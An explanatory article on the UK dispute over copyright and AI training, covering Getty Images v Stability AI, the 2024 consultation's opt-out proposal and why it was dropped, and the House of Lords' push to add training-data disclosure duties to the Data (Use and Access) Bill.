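# The UK dispute over AI and copyright, and its effect on the planned frontier AI bill

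## Copyright law on AI training, and the government's three separate plans in 2024

In December 2024 the UK government proposed to let AI developers train their models on copyright works unless the owners objected. Writers, musicians, publishers and picture agencies fought the plan, and the House of Lords sided with them and tried to add a duty to disclose training data to a bill on another subject. Ministers got that bill through in June 2025 by promising to settle copyright in later legislation. The promise then became tied to a separate, already overdue law on frontier AI, the usual term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As of December 2026 Parliament has passed neither a copyright reform for AI nor a frontier AI law.

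The copyright dispute has little to do with the subject of the frontier AI bill. The dispute is about the material used to train a model and who gets paid for it, while the bill was about what a finished model might do. In 2024 the government was handling the two separately, and the copyright problem was much older.

### Why training involves copying

A generative AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, software runs many examples through the model, measures how far off its predictions are, and adjusts the weights to make the next predictions slightly more accurate. To do this, the developer must have the examples available, which means copying them.

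The evidence in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a High Court case about the image generator Stable Diffusion, describes the steps in training. Stability AI, the company behind the model, said the process began with downloading a copy of each image in the dataset to storage at Amazon. In each round of training, machines fetched images from that store and made temporary copies in the memory of the chips that did the calculations. One dataset used in the work takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the early versions fit in a file of 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times smaller. The weights record statistical patterns that the images have in common, and are too small to hold all the images themselves.

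Under the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, the owner of a work has the exclusive right to copy it in the UK. Section 17 defines copying to include storing a work electronically in any medium and making copies that are transient or incidental to some other use. On that wording, the pictures in the Amazon store are copies, and so are those that exist only for a moment on a chip. The legal difficulty for developers is that they have to copy a work before they can train on it. Copyright leaves facts free for anyone to use, and developers can fairly say that training draws only general patterns out of a work, but that argument doesn't cover the initial copying.

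Anyone who copies without a licence therefore needs an exception. American developers rely on fair use, a flexible defence in which a court weighs factors such as the purpose of the copying and the harm to the owner's market. English law has no equivalent, as the law firm Sidley noted in *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision* (2025). It instead lists specific exceptions. Section 29A, which dates from 2014, is the closest to AI training. It covers text and data mining (TDM), which means copying large amounts of material so that software can analyse it.

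Section 29A lets people who already have lawful access to a work, for instance through a library subscription, copy it for computational analysis if their sole purpose is non-commercial research. They must acknowledge the source unless that is impractical. A publisher cannot remove this right through its subscription terms. But anyone who passes a copy on, or uses it for another purpose, infringes copyright unless the owner has agreed. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, a guide for researchers, warns that the exception does not cover any purpose that makes a profit, even indirectly. So a linguist at a university can mine a million newspaper articles to study how English is changing, but needs the copyright owners' permission to pass the collection to a company building a commercial chatbot. The company would also need permission to copy the articles itself.

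The natural reading of the Act is that a company infringes copyright if it trains a commercial model in Britain on unlicensed works. The case that seemed certain to test this reading ended without a ruling on it.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images licenses photographs and video to newspapers, broadcasters and advertisers. In January 2023 it sent Stability AI a letter of claim, alleging that Stability had scraped millions of Getty's pictures from the web to train Stable Diffusion. Getty then sued in the High Court in London, and the trial took place in June 2025.

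Getty's central complaint was about training, but UK copyright, like other national copyright laws, restricts only acts that happen within the country. Stability AI is an English company, but that does not matter if the copying happens elsewhere. Shortly before closing submissions, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of any training in the UK and dropped the claim. It also dropped a claim about pictures the model had produced, because Stability AI had by then blocked the prompts in question.

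That left Getty to challenge the foreign training through the finished model. The Act forbids importing an "infringing copy" into the UK for business, or distributing one, if the person responsible knows or has reason to believe that it is one. Section 27 adds that an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The rule stops people from printing pirated books overseas and shipping them in. Getty argued that it also covered the weights of Stable Diffusion, because making them had required copying Getty's pictures in a way that would have been unlawful in the UK, and people in the UK had since downloaded them.

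Stability AI first argued that an "article" has to be a physical object. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, rejected this. The Act refers to storage in any medium, and she held that courts should read those words to include cloud storage, which did not exist when Parliament wrote them. She accepted the company's other argument, that an infringing copy has to be a copy. She relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about a memory chip that held Sony's data for a fraction of a second. The chip was an infringing copy only while it held the data. The weights of Stable Diffusion had never contained any of Getty's pictures, even briefly, and Getty did not claim that they had. She said the copying that took place while Stability AI made the weights was "of no relevance".

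Getty's lawyers had warned that companies could now copy works abroad and bring the resulting models into the UK. The judge replied that Parliament cannot have meant the rule on infringing copies to cover something that is not an infringing copy. This reading of the statute is coherent, but it leaves the gap that Getty described.

Some of the High Court's reasoning depends on the facts of the case. The experts agreed that image models can memorise individual pictures, most likely when the training set contains many duplicates, and can then produce near-identical versions. Nobody showed that Stable Diffusion had memorised a Getty picture. A claimant who could prove memorisation would raise a question the court did not have to decide.

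More importantly, the court did not rule on whether training infringed copyright. Getty withdrew that claim so late that the judge required the final order to record this, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) calls the outcome remarkable because the case produced no finding on the issue that arguably matters most to both industries. Getty did win a narrow point on trade marks, over fake Getty watermarks in some of the model's pictures.

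In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", saying the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025) reported that each side had by then spent more than £7 million, far more than a freelance photographer could afford. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, and the High Court's interpretation stands unless that court disagrees. The law firm Pinsent Masons titled its preview of the hearing *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal cannot establish whether training in the UK is lawful, because Getty has dropped its claim about training.

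Even a win for Getty might do little for people whose work was used to train the best-known chatbots. The judge also made findings on the facts in case a higher court overruled her. She found that downloading the weights to a computer in the UK would count as importing them, and there may have been millions of such downloads. Using the model through a website that runs on servers abroad would not count, because no copy reaches the user. Most leading commercial models work in the second way, with the developer keeping the weights and customers sending requests over the internet.

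UK copyright law therefore looks strict inside the country but has very little effect outside it. A developer who worries about the law can train elsewhere. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that training often takes place where copyright law is most flexible. It names the United States, the European Union and Japan as places where training on publicly available works without negotiating a licence is lawful under certain conditions, or where there is an argument that it is. Copyright is only one factor in where a company trains, as the government acknowledges. Still, owners had a right they could seldom enforce against the largest developers, and developers had one more reason to train abroad. Both sides had grounds to complain about the law, but they wanted opposite changes.

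### Three plans in 2024

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and inherited a full agenda on technology. The laws it could pass depended partly on the parliamentary calendar. A session of Parliament usually lasts about a year, though the government can extend it. Each session opens with the King's Speech, a list of planned bills that ministers write and the King reads out. Ministers can also introduce bills that are not on the list, and may never introduce some that are. Departments compete for scarce debating time, and a bill that has not passed by the end of the session lapses unless Parliament agrees to carry it over. A proposal that misses its chance in one session will often have to wait for the next speech.

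**The frontier AI bill.** Labour's manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Until then, those companies had dealt with the government voluntarily. In 2023, the previous Conservative government had set up the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The institute had no power to demand access to models, so it tested only what developers agreed to share.

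The King's Speech of 17 July 2024 was more guarded than the manifesto. It said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. That wording commits ministers to very little. The accompanying briefing pack described each planned bill but did not include an AI bill.

The government never published a draft of the bill, so its contents are known only from ministers' remarks and press reports. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference in November 2024 that legislation would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations and give AISI more independence from ministers. The original plan did not cover copyright. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that it had been a short bill, aimed at large language models, which would have made companies hand their models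 over to AISI for testing.

**The data bill.** The Conservatives had spent much of the previous Parliament on a Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which fell when Rishi Sunak called the election. Labour kept a good deal of it in a successor, which it listed in the King's Speech and introduced in the Lords on 23 October 2024 as the Data (Use and Access) Bill.

Most of the bill dealt with the basic systems of a digital economy. It would let customers tell a company to share their data with other firms, as people in the UK can already do with their bank accounts. It would also give digital identity checks a legal basis, move the registers of births and deaths from paper to electronic form, and support a national map of underground pipes and cables. Other parts would loosen some data protection rules and reorganise the regulator that enforces them. Ministers expected the bill to add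 £10 billion to the economy over ten years. The version they introduced to Parliament had no clause on copyright or AI training, though the Lords soon tried to add some.

On 17 December 2024 the government opened a public consultation on copyright and AI, which ran until 25 February 2025. It asked how the law should treat the use of copyright works to train AI models, and set out four options. Ministers normally hold this kind of consultation before settling on a bill, and the King's Speech had not promised one on copyright. At the end of 2024, only the data bill was before Parliament. The frontier AI bill existed only as a sentence in a speech and some remarks by a minister, and copyright reform was still a set of questions to the public.

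## The opt-out proposal, the arguments over it, and why it was dropped

Ministers made their case for changing copyright law in the Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright and AI* (2024), which opened the consultation on 17 December. They argued that the existing law protected nobody in practice because the leading developers trained their models abroad. This left creators with rights they could not use, and put small British AI firms that could not easily do the same at a disadvantage. Ministers did not want to wait for the courts, which might take years to settle the law or never settle it.

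### The four options

The paper numbered its options from 0 to 3. Option 0 was to leave the law unchanged. Under option 1, developers would need an express licence for every copyright work they trained on, and a company offering its services in the UK could not avoid the rule by training elsewhere. Covering training abroad would have closed the gap that Getty's case later exposed. Option 2 was a broad exception, similar to Singapore's, which would let anyone with lawful access to a work mine it for any purpose, and the owner could not refuse.

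Ministers preferred option 3, the opt-out exception. It would have let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had reserved the rights, in which case they would have needed a licence. The EU has had a similar rule since 2019. Option 3 would also have required developers to disclose which works they had trained on and how they had obtained them (input transparency). Ministers thought option 0 would prolong the uncertainty, option 1 would drive AI companies away and might keep the most capable models out of the UK, and option 2 would leave owners with no control.

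They would introduce the exception only if owners had effective ways to reserve their rights, and they admitted that the existing tools had "significant technical limitations". They were therefore asking people to judge a system before anyone had built the part that owners would depend on. The frontier AI bill appeared in the paper's opening summary, but only as a separate commitment.

### One photograph under the opt-out exception

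Suppose a photographer posts a picture on her own public website. Under option 3, a company training a commercial model in Britain would no longer have needed her permission to copy it. The company would have had lawful access because the picture was on the open web, and it could have copied the picture for free unless she had reserved her rights in a machine-readable form. Firms that compile datasets for developers would probably have had the same freedom. In its March 2026 report, the UK government cited a German case, *Kneschke v LAION*, in which the Hamburg courts held that the EU exception covers compiling such datasets.

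To opt out, she would most likely have used robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a website. Crawlers are programs that go from page to page downloading what they find, and the file lists which of them may visit and which parts of the site they may copy. A crawler that follows the file reads it first and skips whatever she has closed off. A developer that ignored her opt-out and copied the picture in the UK would have infringed her copyright.

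Robots.txt has limits even when every crawler obeys it. The Intellectual Property Office acknowledged that the file cannot reserve rights in an individual work or distinguish between different uses of a work. A photographer, for example, usually wants search engines to index her pictures so that customers can find her. If the same crawler also collects training data, she cannot use robots.txt to block the collection without also blocking the indexing.

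Her robots.txt file also doesn't cover copies on other people's sites. A newspaper may have bought the harbour picture, and strangers may have posted it on social media. She could put a notice in the image file's metadata, which is information that travels with the picture. But platforms often strip metadata out when users upload files, and the Association of Photographers told the consultation that metadata "cannot be locked". Ministers knew about the problem of unmarked copies, but suggested in their paper only that it "may be desirable" for a reservation to cover them.

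Some crawlers ignore robots.txt, which is a voluntary standard. The News Media Association, which represents newspaper publishers, said that some AI developers got round blocks by imitating human readers and switching between internet addresses. The new rule would have given owners a legal claim against a company that did this in Britain, if they could detect it, but a much weaker one against a company that copied abroad.

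The proposal also raised the question of how an opt-out would apply to works that developers had already copied. Alina Trapova of University College London asked whether an opt-out could take effect after the mining had happened. Many owners wanted a reservation to bind every developer and cover every copy. OpenAI objected that developers would then need to conduct a legal review for each new training run to find newly reserved works, remove them and retrain. A central register of reserved works would help with datasets that developers already hold, and the European Commission has commissioned a study of such a register. But deleting a work from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it.

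### The arguments and the evidence

Creators objected to the principle of an opt-out as well as to how it would work. UK Music, the music industry's umbrella body, said that consent "must be obtained, never assumed". Creators also feared competition from AI-generated work. A model trained on a composer's music can produce music for the same clients, so the composer may lose commissions as well as a licence fee. Rights holders who wanted to sell licences said they would be "competing with free", because developers could use the work of anyone who had not opted out without paying for it.

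A licensing market already existed that the exception could undercut. The UK government cited an estimate of about £40 million a year for OpenAI's deal with News Corp, and the Publishers Association reported that UK academic publishers earned £335 million from commercial text and data mining licences in 2021. Little of this money reaches individuals directly. About 14 deals in 2024 involved content companies with UK parents, all of them in news or academic publishing, and many of the known deals are for private or paywalled material. HarperCollins reportedly offered $5,000 per book, split equally between author and publisher. Developers were not yet offering to pay people such as photographers with public websites, so for them the exception mostly threatened possible future income.

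Her stronger complaint was about the work of opting out. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economic impact assessment published with the March report, supports her. Officials found that option 3 would impose the highest compliance costs on owners, who would have to set up their reservations, maintain them and watch for breaches. These costs would be heaviest for small businesses, and 93% of firms in the creative industries have fewer than ten staff. The officials could not say whether creators' income would rise or fall. If owners opted out in large numbers and developers respected their choice, licensing might grow. If not, free material might displace paid material.

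AI developers argued that training would go to the countries with the most permissive laws. The UK government had evidence that training was already happening elsewhere, as officials knew of no frontier models being trained in UK data centres. UK companies produced about 11% of the world's notable AI models in 2010–14, 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025. It is much less clear how much of this is due to copyright, because energy costs and access to computing power matter too. In one survey, about a third of UK AI start-ups said they were considering relocating. Over a quarter of those gave better funding and a larger market as reasons, while just over a tenth mentioned regulation of any kind. Meanwhile, the UK AI sector more than doubled its output in a year, to £12 billion in 2024, under the copyright law that developers objected to.

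Some developers thought option 3 was too strict. They expected that if opting out were easy, so many owners would do it that the exception would be of little use. OpenAI and Anthropic argued for option 2, while Google supported a modified option 3. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, told the UK government that developers would train on British work whether or not the owners opted out, and that the UK would miss the economic benefit.

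Creators expected opting out to be so difficult that few would manage it, which would turn option 3 into option 2, while developers expected it to be easy enough to leave them roughly where they were. The proposal's basic weakness was that the better the opt-out worked for owners, the less developers would gain from the exception. Ministers hoped for something in between, with owners licensing their most valuable work and developers using the rest for free. That could have happened, but officials had no good way of estimating how many people would opt out.

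Ministers were right that existing law gave creators little power over the largest developers, but they overstated the point, since publishers and picture libraries were selling licences under it. Their proposal was also poorly suited to the problem. A British opt-out has no legal force over copying in California, and option 3 put no copyright conditions on models trained abroad. The UK government conceded in the assessment that reserving rights was unlikely to have much legal effect while developers could keep training elsewhere. Ministers had hoped to attract that training to Britain, where the opt-out would be binding, but a company already relying on American fair use had little reason to move for an exception that copyright owners could opt out of.

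Option 1, the only one that would have applied UK copyright rules to models trained abroad, carried a different risk, that developers would delay or withdraw their models in the UK. Officials gave the example of Meta, which cancelled the European release of one of its Llama models in 2024, though they added that the EU's transparency rules had not led companies to pull out. A withdrawal would also affect businesses across the economy that use these models. The OECD's estimates imply that AI adoption could add between £55 billion and £140 billion to UK output in 2030.

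Those figures estimate what AI might be worth to the country, not how much of that value any copyright rule would add or remove. The UK government did not estimate the monetary cost or benefit of any of the four options, or name a preferred one. Some of its evidence came from interested parties, including a survey by the CCIA, a technology trade body whose members largely want a TDM exception. In that survey, 83% of respondents said that a transparency requirement would probably delay AI services in the UK. Only about 1% of businesses told the Office for National Statistics that legal risks over copyright were preventing or delaying their use of AI. That is weak support for the idea that copyright was holding back the wider economy, although it is limited evidence about the firms that build models.

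### The protests and the replies

In October 2024, before ministers published their plan, more than 10,000 creators signed an open statement against unlicensed AI training. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer, organised the statement. He had resigned from Stability AI over the company's view that such training was fair use.

On 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, Annie Lennox and Damon Albarn, released a silent album called *Is This What We Want?*. The album, another of Newton-Rex's projects, consists of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. Its 12 track titles spell out "The British government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies". The same day, national and regional newspapers replaced their front pages with a shared design for the Make It Fair campaign, which urged readers to write to their MPs.

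The protests continued after the consultation closed. In May 2025 more than 400 artists and other creative figures, including Paul McCartney, Dua Lipa and Elton John, wrote to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, to support the disclosure rule the Lords were trying to add to the data bill. On 18 May Elton John told the BBC that the government were "absolute losers" and that he was prepared to fight them in court.

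The National Law Review described the owners' campaign as well coordinated, and the replies to the consultation suggest the same. There were 11,520 replies, about 10,110 through an online survey and 1,410 by email. A team of around 80 officials read them all without using AI. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December progress statement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports that 88% of the online replies favoured option 1, 7% option 0, 3% option 3 and 0.5% option 2.

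In March 2026 the UK government published new figures that included preferences sent by email. Option 1 fell to 81% and option 0 rose to 10%. Option 3, the government's own proposal, stayed at 3%, or roughly 350 replies.

More than 3,000 replies used template answers that organisations and individuals had circulated, and officials counted each one separately. Even if all of these backed option 1 and are excluded, nearly three-quarters of the remaining replies favoured it. A greater problem is that people chose whether to take part. Creators feared for their livelihoods and had a strong reason to reply, while a business that uses a chatbot had very little. Most replies from the technology sector favoured options 2 or 3, but there were far fewer of them. The replies are therefore good evidence of how creators felt, but not of what the public wanted.

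Support for option 1 was also milder than its wording suggests. Many of its backers were content with existing copyright law and wanted it better enforced, above all through transparency about training material. More than 90% of those who answered the question online said developers should disclose the sources of this material. Creators often wanted enough detail to identify individual works. Technology companies accepted disclosure in general terms but wanted the industry to lead it, and warned that listing every work would be expensive and could reveal trade secrets.

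### The two reports of March 2026

On 6 March 2026 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee sided firmly with creators in its report *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026). The committee blamed widespread unlicensed use and a lack of transparency rather than outdated law, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026). As the law firm Mishcon de Reya explained in *AI and copyright* (2026), the committee asked the government to rule out a commercial text and data mining exception with an opt-out, and to make developers disclose more about their training data than the EU requires. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, noted that the committee also wanted ministers to state urgently that developers operating in the UK should obtain licences.

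Peers called it a "poor bet" to weaken the creative industries for the sake of AI. They compared the £124 billion that the creative industries contributed in 2023 with the AI sector's £12 billion in 2024, Broadcast reported. This comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because the official definition of the creative industries includes software and computer services, which made up 42% of the total in 2024 and contain a good part of the AI sector.

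In the UK government's own report, published on 18 March, ministers said that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". They cited strong opposition, gaps in the evidence, and the speed at which AI and other countries' laws were changing. This fell short of what the committee had asked for, because ministers did not rule out returning to the idea. They also decided not to pursue option 2 "at this time", and not to extend copyright law to models trained abroad, which would have been the biggest change under option 1. The existing law therefore stayed in place, although ministers had written fifteen months earlier that the status quo could not continue.

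Ministers left open a narrower exception, perhaps for scientific research or for public-interest work such as detecting harmful content online. It could exclude models whose output competes with the originals, so a company could not rely on it to copy songs for a music generator. Ministers also mentioned a compulsory licence, which India is considering, under which developers could use any work they could lawfully access but would have to pay for it. The government promised to gather more evidence on the alternatives but did not commit to any.

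The government proposed to develop best practice on input transparency with industry and to keep monitoring the rules in the EU and California. It would leave licensing to the market for now, while supporting a pilot marketplace for digitised cultural material involving 12 institutions. Officials had also commissioned research into how creative businesses deal with AI licensing, and planned to study how copyright affects AI developers. The government's firmest proposal for changing copyright law was to end protection for works that a computer generates without a human author, a separate issue from training. Ministers gave no date for legislation on training, and said any future bill would come with a full impact assessment.

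## How the Lords used the data bill to press for disclosure of training data

The Lords kept adding a new duty to disclose training data to the data bill, and the Commons kept taking it out. The bill never contained the opt-out exception, but many people thought it did because ministers were consulting on the exception while the bill was going through Parliament. Chris Bryant, the minister steering the bill through the Commons, complained about the confusion on 10 June 2025, according to a transcript of the debate on the website Westminster Brief. The Guardian had written of an "AI Bill" that would let technology companies use copyrighted material, and a presenter on the BBC's *Today* programme had repeated the error. Bryant said the programme had since apologised and corrected the record. He told MPs that the bill did not propose changing copyright "in any regard whatsoever". Creators therefore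 kept all their existing rights when the Lords lost.

On 22 May Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrongly told the Commons that the bill "does not mention AI or copyright". On 7 May the government had amended the long title, the list of purposes at the head of a bill, to include "works protected by copyright and the development of artificial intelligence systems", as TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) shows. It had also added clauses requiring itself to publish two documents on the subject. Those clauses did not alter copyright law, so Bryant's claim was accurate. He acknowledged that the government had added them in response to the campaign in the Lords.

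### Kidron's argument

Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party), led that campaign. She chairs the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online. She had already proposed a copyright amendment to a digital markets bill when Labour was in opposition. In January 2024, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a Labour peer, said she hoped that bill would deliver "long-overdue copyright protection". By 2025 Jones was the minister arguing against Kidron, who reminded her of the remark, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*.

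Kidron's case rested on how copyright is enforced. The government does not enforce it, so an owner who suspects infringement usually has to sue, and needs evidence that a particular company copied a particular work. Owners have struggled to get this evidence because developers disclose so little, as the law firm HSF Kramer noted in *Data Use and Access Bill amendments could require transparency from webcrawlers* (2025). "What you cannot see, you cannot enforce," Kidron told the Lords on 19 May, in a debate republished by Parallel Parliament. If developers had to say which works they had used and how they had obtained them, owners could enforce their rights themselves, and developers would have more reason to buy licences.

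Disclosure is of limited use because UK copyright does not cover copying in other countries. Kyle told MPs on 22 May that AI models had already absorbed much creative work, usually abroad, and that Britain did not have the "extraterritorial reach" to undo this. Kidron had pointed out in the Lords on 19 May that developers keep retraining their models on new material, and that some of the works at risk do not exist yet. Her argument is a good answer to Kyle's point that the copying has already happened, but it does not address his point that most of it happens abroad. Disclosure could still have helped owners to sue abroad or to bargain for a licence.

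### The first three versions

Peers raised the scraping of creative work in November 2024, in their first general debate on the bill. Jones said only that the government was developing an approach and would announce details later. The consultation opened the following month. On 28 January 2025, before it had closed, the Lords backed a package of Kidron's amendments by 145 votes to 126. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows that the vote was formally on a minor part of the package, about how the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, would report on enforcing the new rules.

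The main provisions went much further. Press Gazette reported that they would have applied UK copyright law to AI companies wherever they were based and forced web crawler operators to identify themselves. Copyright owners would have been able to find out when, where and how developers had used their work. Government MPs, who had a large majority in the Commons, removed the clauses in committee. Kidron later said that ministers had called the clauses too comprehensive. The government instead offered an economic impact assessment and a report on AI and copyright, both due within 12 months of the bill becoming law.

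When the two Houses disagree on a bill, it goes back and forth between them until they agree on a text, a stage known as ping-pong. Labour had barely a fifth of the seats in the Lords, so Kidron could win there with support from the other parties and the crossbenches. The government could then reverse the result in the Commons.

Her next version, amendment 49B, passed on 12 May by 272 votes to 125. The Conservative front bench had helped her find wording it could support. The amendment would no longer have extended UK copyright law to foreign companies, and it left the details to regulations, which ministers would have had to put before Parliament in draft within 12 months. The regulations could be lighter for small firms, but the main duty was still demanding. Under the text published by UK Parliament, any company offering an AI model to a significant number of people in the UK would have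 had to publish information about its training data and give copyright owners a way to identify each of their works in it. It would also have had to name its crawlers and state each one's purpose and the legal entity behind it. The regulations had to provide for enforcement, using powers to investigate and fine from another part of the bill.

MPs rejected 49B two days later by 294 votes to 168, according to TheyWorkForYou. Their formal reason was that it would involve "charges on public funds". The Commons has the last word on taxes and public spending, and a right called financial privilege lets it reject a Lords amendment solely because it involves public money. By convention the Lords do not then insist on the amendment, though they may propose a different one.

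Kidron therefore replaced compulsory enforcement with a provision that the regulations "may" include it. Amendment 49D still required ministers to make regulations giving owners "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" about which of their works a developer had used and how it had got them. She also dropped the separate rules on crawlers and accepted that the government's report should come first. Draft regulations would be due within six months of the report, which could be up to 18 months after the bill became law.

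The Lords passed Baroness Kidron's amendment 49D on 19 May by 289 votes to 118, her largest majority, according to UK Parliament, although the news site PYMNTS (2025) reported 287 votes in favour. Eighteen Labour peers voted for it, as did 123 Conservatives, even though Viscount Camrose had said for the Conservative front bench that the government had to get its bill at some point. Baroness Butler-Sloss, a crossbencher, said she had never before voted against a government in a second round of ping-pong.

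Jones argued that 49D jumped "from reporting on four things to regulating one thing". She said that transparency, licensing, payment and technical standards affected one another, and that settling transparency first would limit the choices on the other three. Kyle added on 22 May that the amendment lacked enforcement powers and would leave too much to his successor. The Commons rejected it that day by 195 votes to 124, according to Beyond the Vote (2025), a site that tracks votes in Parliament.

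The Commons again gave financial privilege as its formal reason for rejecting the amendment. Kidron had made enforcement optional to avoid this objection. The Commons chair ruled that the amendment still involved public money, and Kyle then criticised the amendment for lacking enforcement. The ruling did not oblige MPs to reject it, because the chair had also said that the Commons could waive its privilege by agreeing to the amendment.

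Ministers objected throughout to Parliament committing them to any part of a copyright settlement before they had finished the consultation, although Kidron's supporters understandably thought they were changing their objections to suit each draft. Softening the details of the amendment was never likely to be enough, because every version included such a commitment. But the government already said transparency was essential, and its own opt-out proposal had included a disclosure duty. This weakened its position, because a general commitment to disclosure, with the details left until after the report, would have ruled out little that ministers said they wanted.

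### The draft bill and the risk to the whole bill

Kidron's fourth version, Amendment 49F, would have given ministers three months after their report to make a statement on the scale of copyright infringement by AI developers and the harm it was doing. On the same day, they would have had to publish a draft bill with enforceable disclosure requirements, for committees of both Houses to examine. The amendment would not have required them to make regulations or introduce the bill. Kidron called the amendment a "just in case" and said she would have preferred the government to adopt 49D.

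The Lords approved it on 2 June by 242 votes to 116, according to UK Parliament. In the same debate, Jones offered three concessions, according to Westminster Brief. The government's report would also cover models trained overseas and the enforcement of any new rules. The report and the impact assessment would appear within nine months instead of 12. If they were not ready after six months, the technology secretary would give Parliament a progress report. Kidron said she had not heard of the offer before. She welcomed the changes but thought them too small to matter.

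The Commons rejected 49F on 3 June by 317 votes to 185. MPs replied that the statement was unnecessary and that it was not appropriate to demand draft legislation within three months. They no longer gave money as the reason. Westminster Brief reported Bryant's constitutional argument that one session of Parliament cannot bind the next. He said he knew of no Act that had ordered a future bill and specified its contents, and asked who would decide whether a draft with weak enforcement complied. He also thought that a draft bill would delay the real one. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, accused him of "dancing on the head of a pin".

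Bryant's practical question was fair, since judges would be reluctant to assess a minister's draft bill. His argument about binding later sessions was weaker, because Parliament would have been free to reject or rewrite the draft, or to repeal the duty to publish it.

Some MPs suggested a reserve power, which ministers could use or ignore. They cited the Digital Economy Act 2010, in which an earlier Labour government had taken powers to act if illegal music downloading got out of hand. Bryant replied that much of that Act never came into effect, and that Parliament cannot amend regulations, only accept or reject them. On 11 June a peer asked why the government would not take a power it would not have to use. Jones answered that the government's existing powers were sufficient, but did not say which ones. Her answer was hard to reconcile with the government's view that the subject needed comprehensive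 new legislation.

On 4 June the Lords voted by 221 to 116 to insist on 49F. It was the first time they had insisted on a rejected amendment instead of replacing it with a new one. The vote brought the bill closer to double insistence, the deadlock in which each House insists on its position and offers no alternative, so that the bill falls. This was more serious because the bill had started in the Lords. The Parliament Acts, which let the Commons eventually override the Lords, apply only to bills that start in the Commons.

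Jones warned that peers were risking a bill that MPs had repeatedly supported, along with its help for bereaved parents, its new offences covering intimate deepfakes and its economic benefits. She said the elected House had to prevail. Bryant added that both main parties had backed the bill at the general election, and that the Lords by tradition do not obstruct a government's election commitments. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones denied that the bill was a manifesto commitment. Bryant also said delay could endanger the EU's decision on whether personal data could keep flowing freely to Britain.

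Peers who backed Kidron said they were doing the Lords' ordinary job of asking the Commons to think again. Lord Russell of Liverpool cited House of Lords Library research that found 14 bills since 1997 that had started in the Lords and gone through three or more rounds of ping-pong. Eleven had three rounds, one had four and two had five. Bryant said the data bill differed from two earlier bills that had gone through long ping-pong, on terrorism and corporate manslaughter, because those disputes were over something the government had put in and this one was over something it had left out. Russell's figures show that a long dispute was not improper, but that one of this length was rare. The data bill reached its fifth round on 11 June, equalling the longest on his list.

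Kidron was right that the vote on 4 June could not kill the bill by itself. She explained in the debate, published by Westminster Brief, that the Commons could accept her amendment, offer something else, or insist on its position and let the bill fall. She promised to accept whatever it chose and not to press her case again. She had reason to want the bill to pass, because its measures to help coroners investigate children's deaths came from one of her earlier campaigns.

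Her assurance answered the charge that she would wreck the bill well, but it also gave away her bargaining power, because ministers now knew she would not press for another round, whatever they sent back. She was also losing support. Lord Knight of Weymouth, one of the Labour rebels of 19 May, voted with the government on 4 June. He said the government had handled the issue "appallingly", but he feared losing the bill and thought it was time to listen to the elected House.

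In the Commons on 10 June, Bryant quoted Kidron's promise. MPs insisted on rejecting 49F but avoided double insistence by offering an alternative that would put into the bill the concessions Jones had announced on 2 June. The government had already put the same amendments to the Lords on 4 June, but peers insisted on 49F instead.

The next day Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer, proposed an amendment that would have changed the 1988 Copyright Act directly, making AI companies state publicly which copyright works they had used and how they had obtained them. Licensed works would have been exempt. He thought this exemption would encourage licensing, because developers compete on the quality of their data and would pay to keep their sources private. The duty was stronger than the one in 49F, since it would have bound companies without waiting for ministers to act. But Kidron kept her word,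 and Berkeley did not want to put Labour peers through another rebellion, so he withdrew the amendment after the debate. The Lords then accepted the government's text. According to the government chief whip, ping-pong had taken up more than a fifth of the nearly 44 hours that peers had spent on the bill.

### Sections 135 to 137 of the Act

The bill became law on 19 June 2025. Section 135 of the Act requires ministers to assess the economic impact of the options in the consultation, including their effects on copyright owners, AI developers and users. Section 136 requires them to report on the use of copyright works in developing AI and to make proposals. Northridge Law's *Data Use and Access Act 2025* explains that the report's topics include technical standards, developers' access to data and the disclosure of information. They also include overseas training and enforcement, which the government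 added in June. Ministers had nine months to publish both documents. Section 137 required them to report on their progress within six months, unless they had already published both.

Ministers published the progress statement on 15 December 2025, three days before the deadline, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Report and impact assessment on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) on 18 March 2026, the last day allowed. If they had missed either deadline, a court could in principle have ordered them to publish.

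The three sections place duties on the technology secretary but none on AI companies, and they give copyright owners no right to request disclosure. Ministers had to make proposals about disclosure, but the Act does not require the proposals to include a new law, so the March report could comply by suggesting that industry and government develop best practice. The Act also sets no date for a bill or a draft bill, so peers had to rely on what ministers had promised during the debates.

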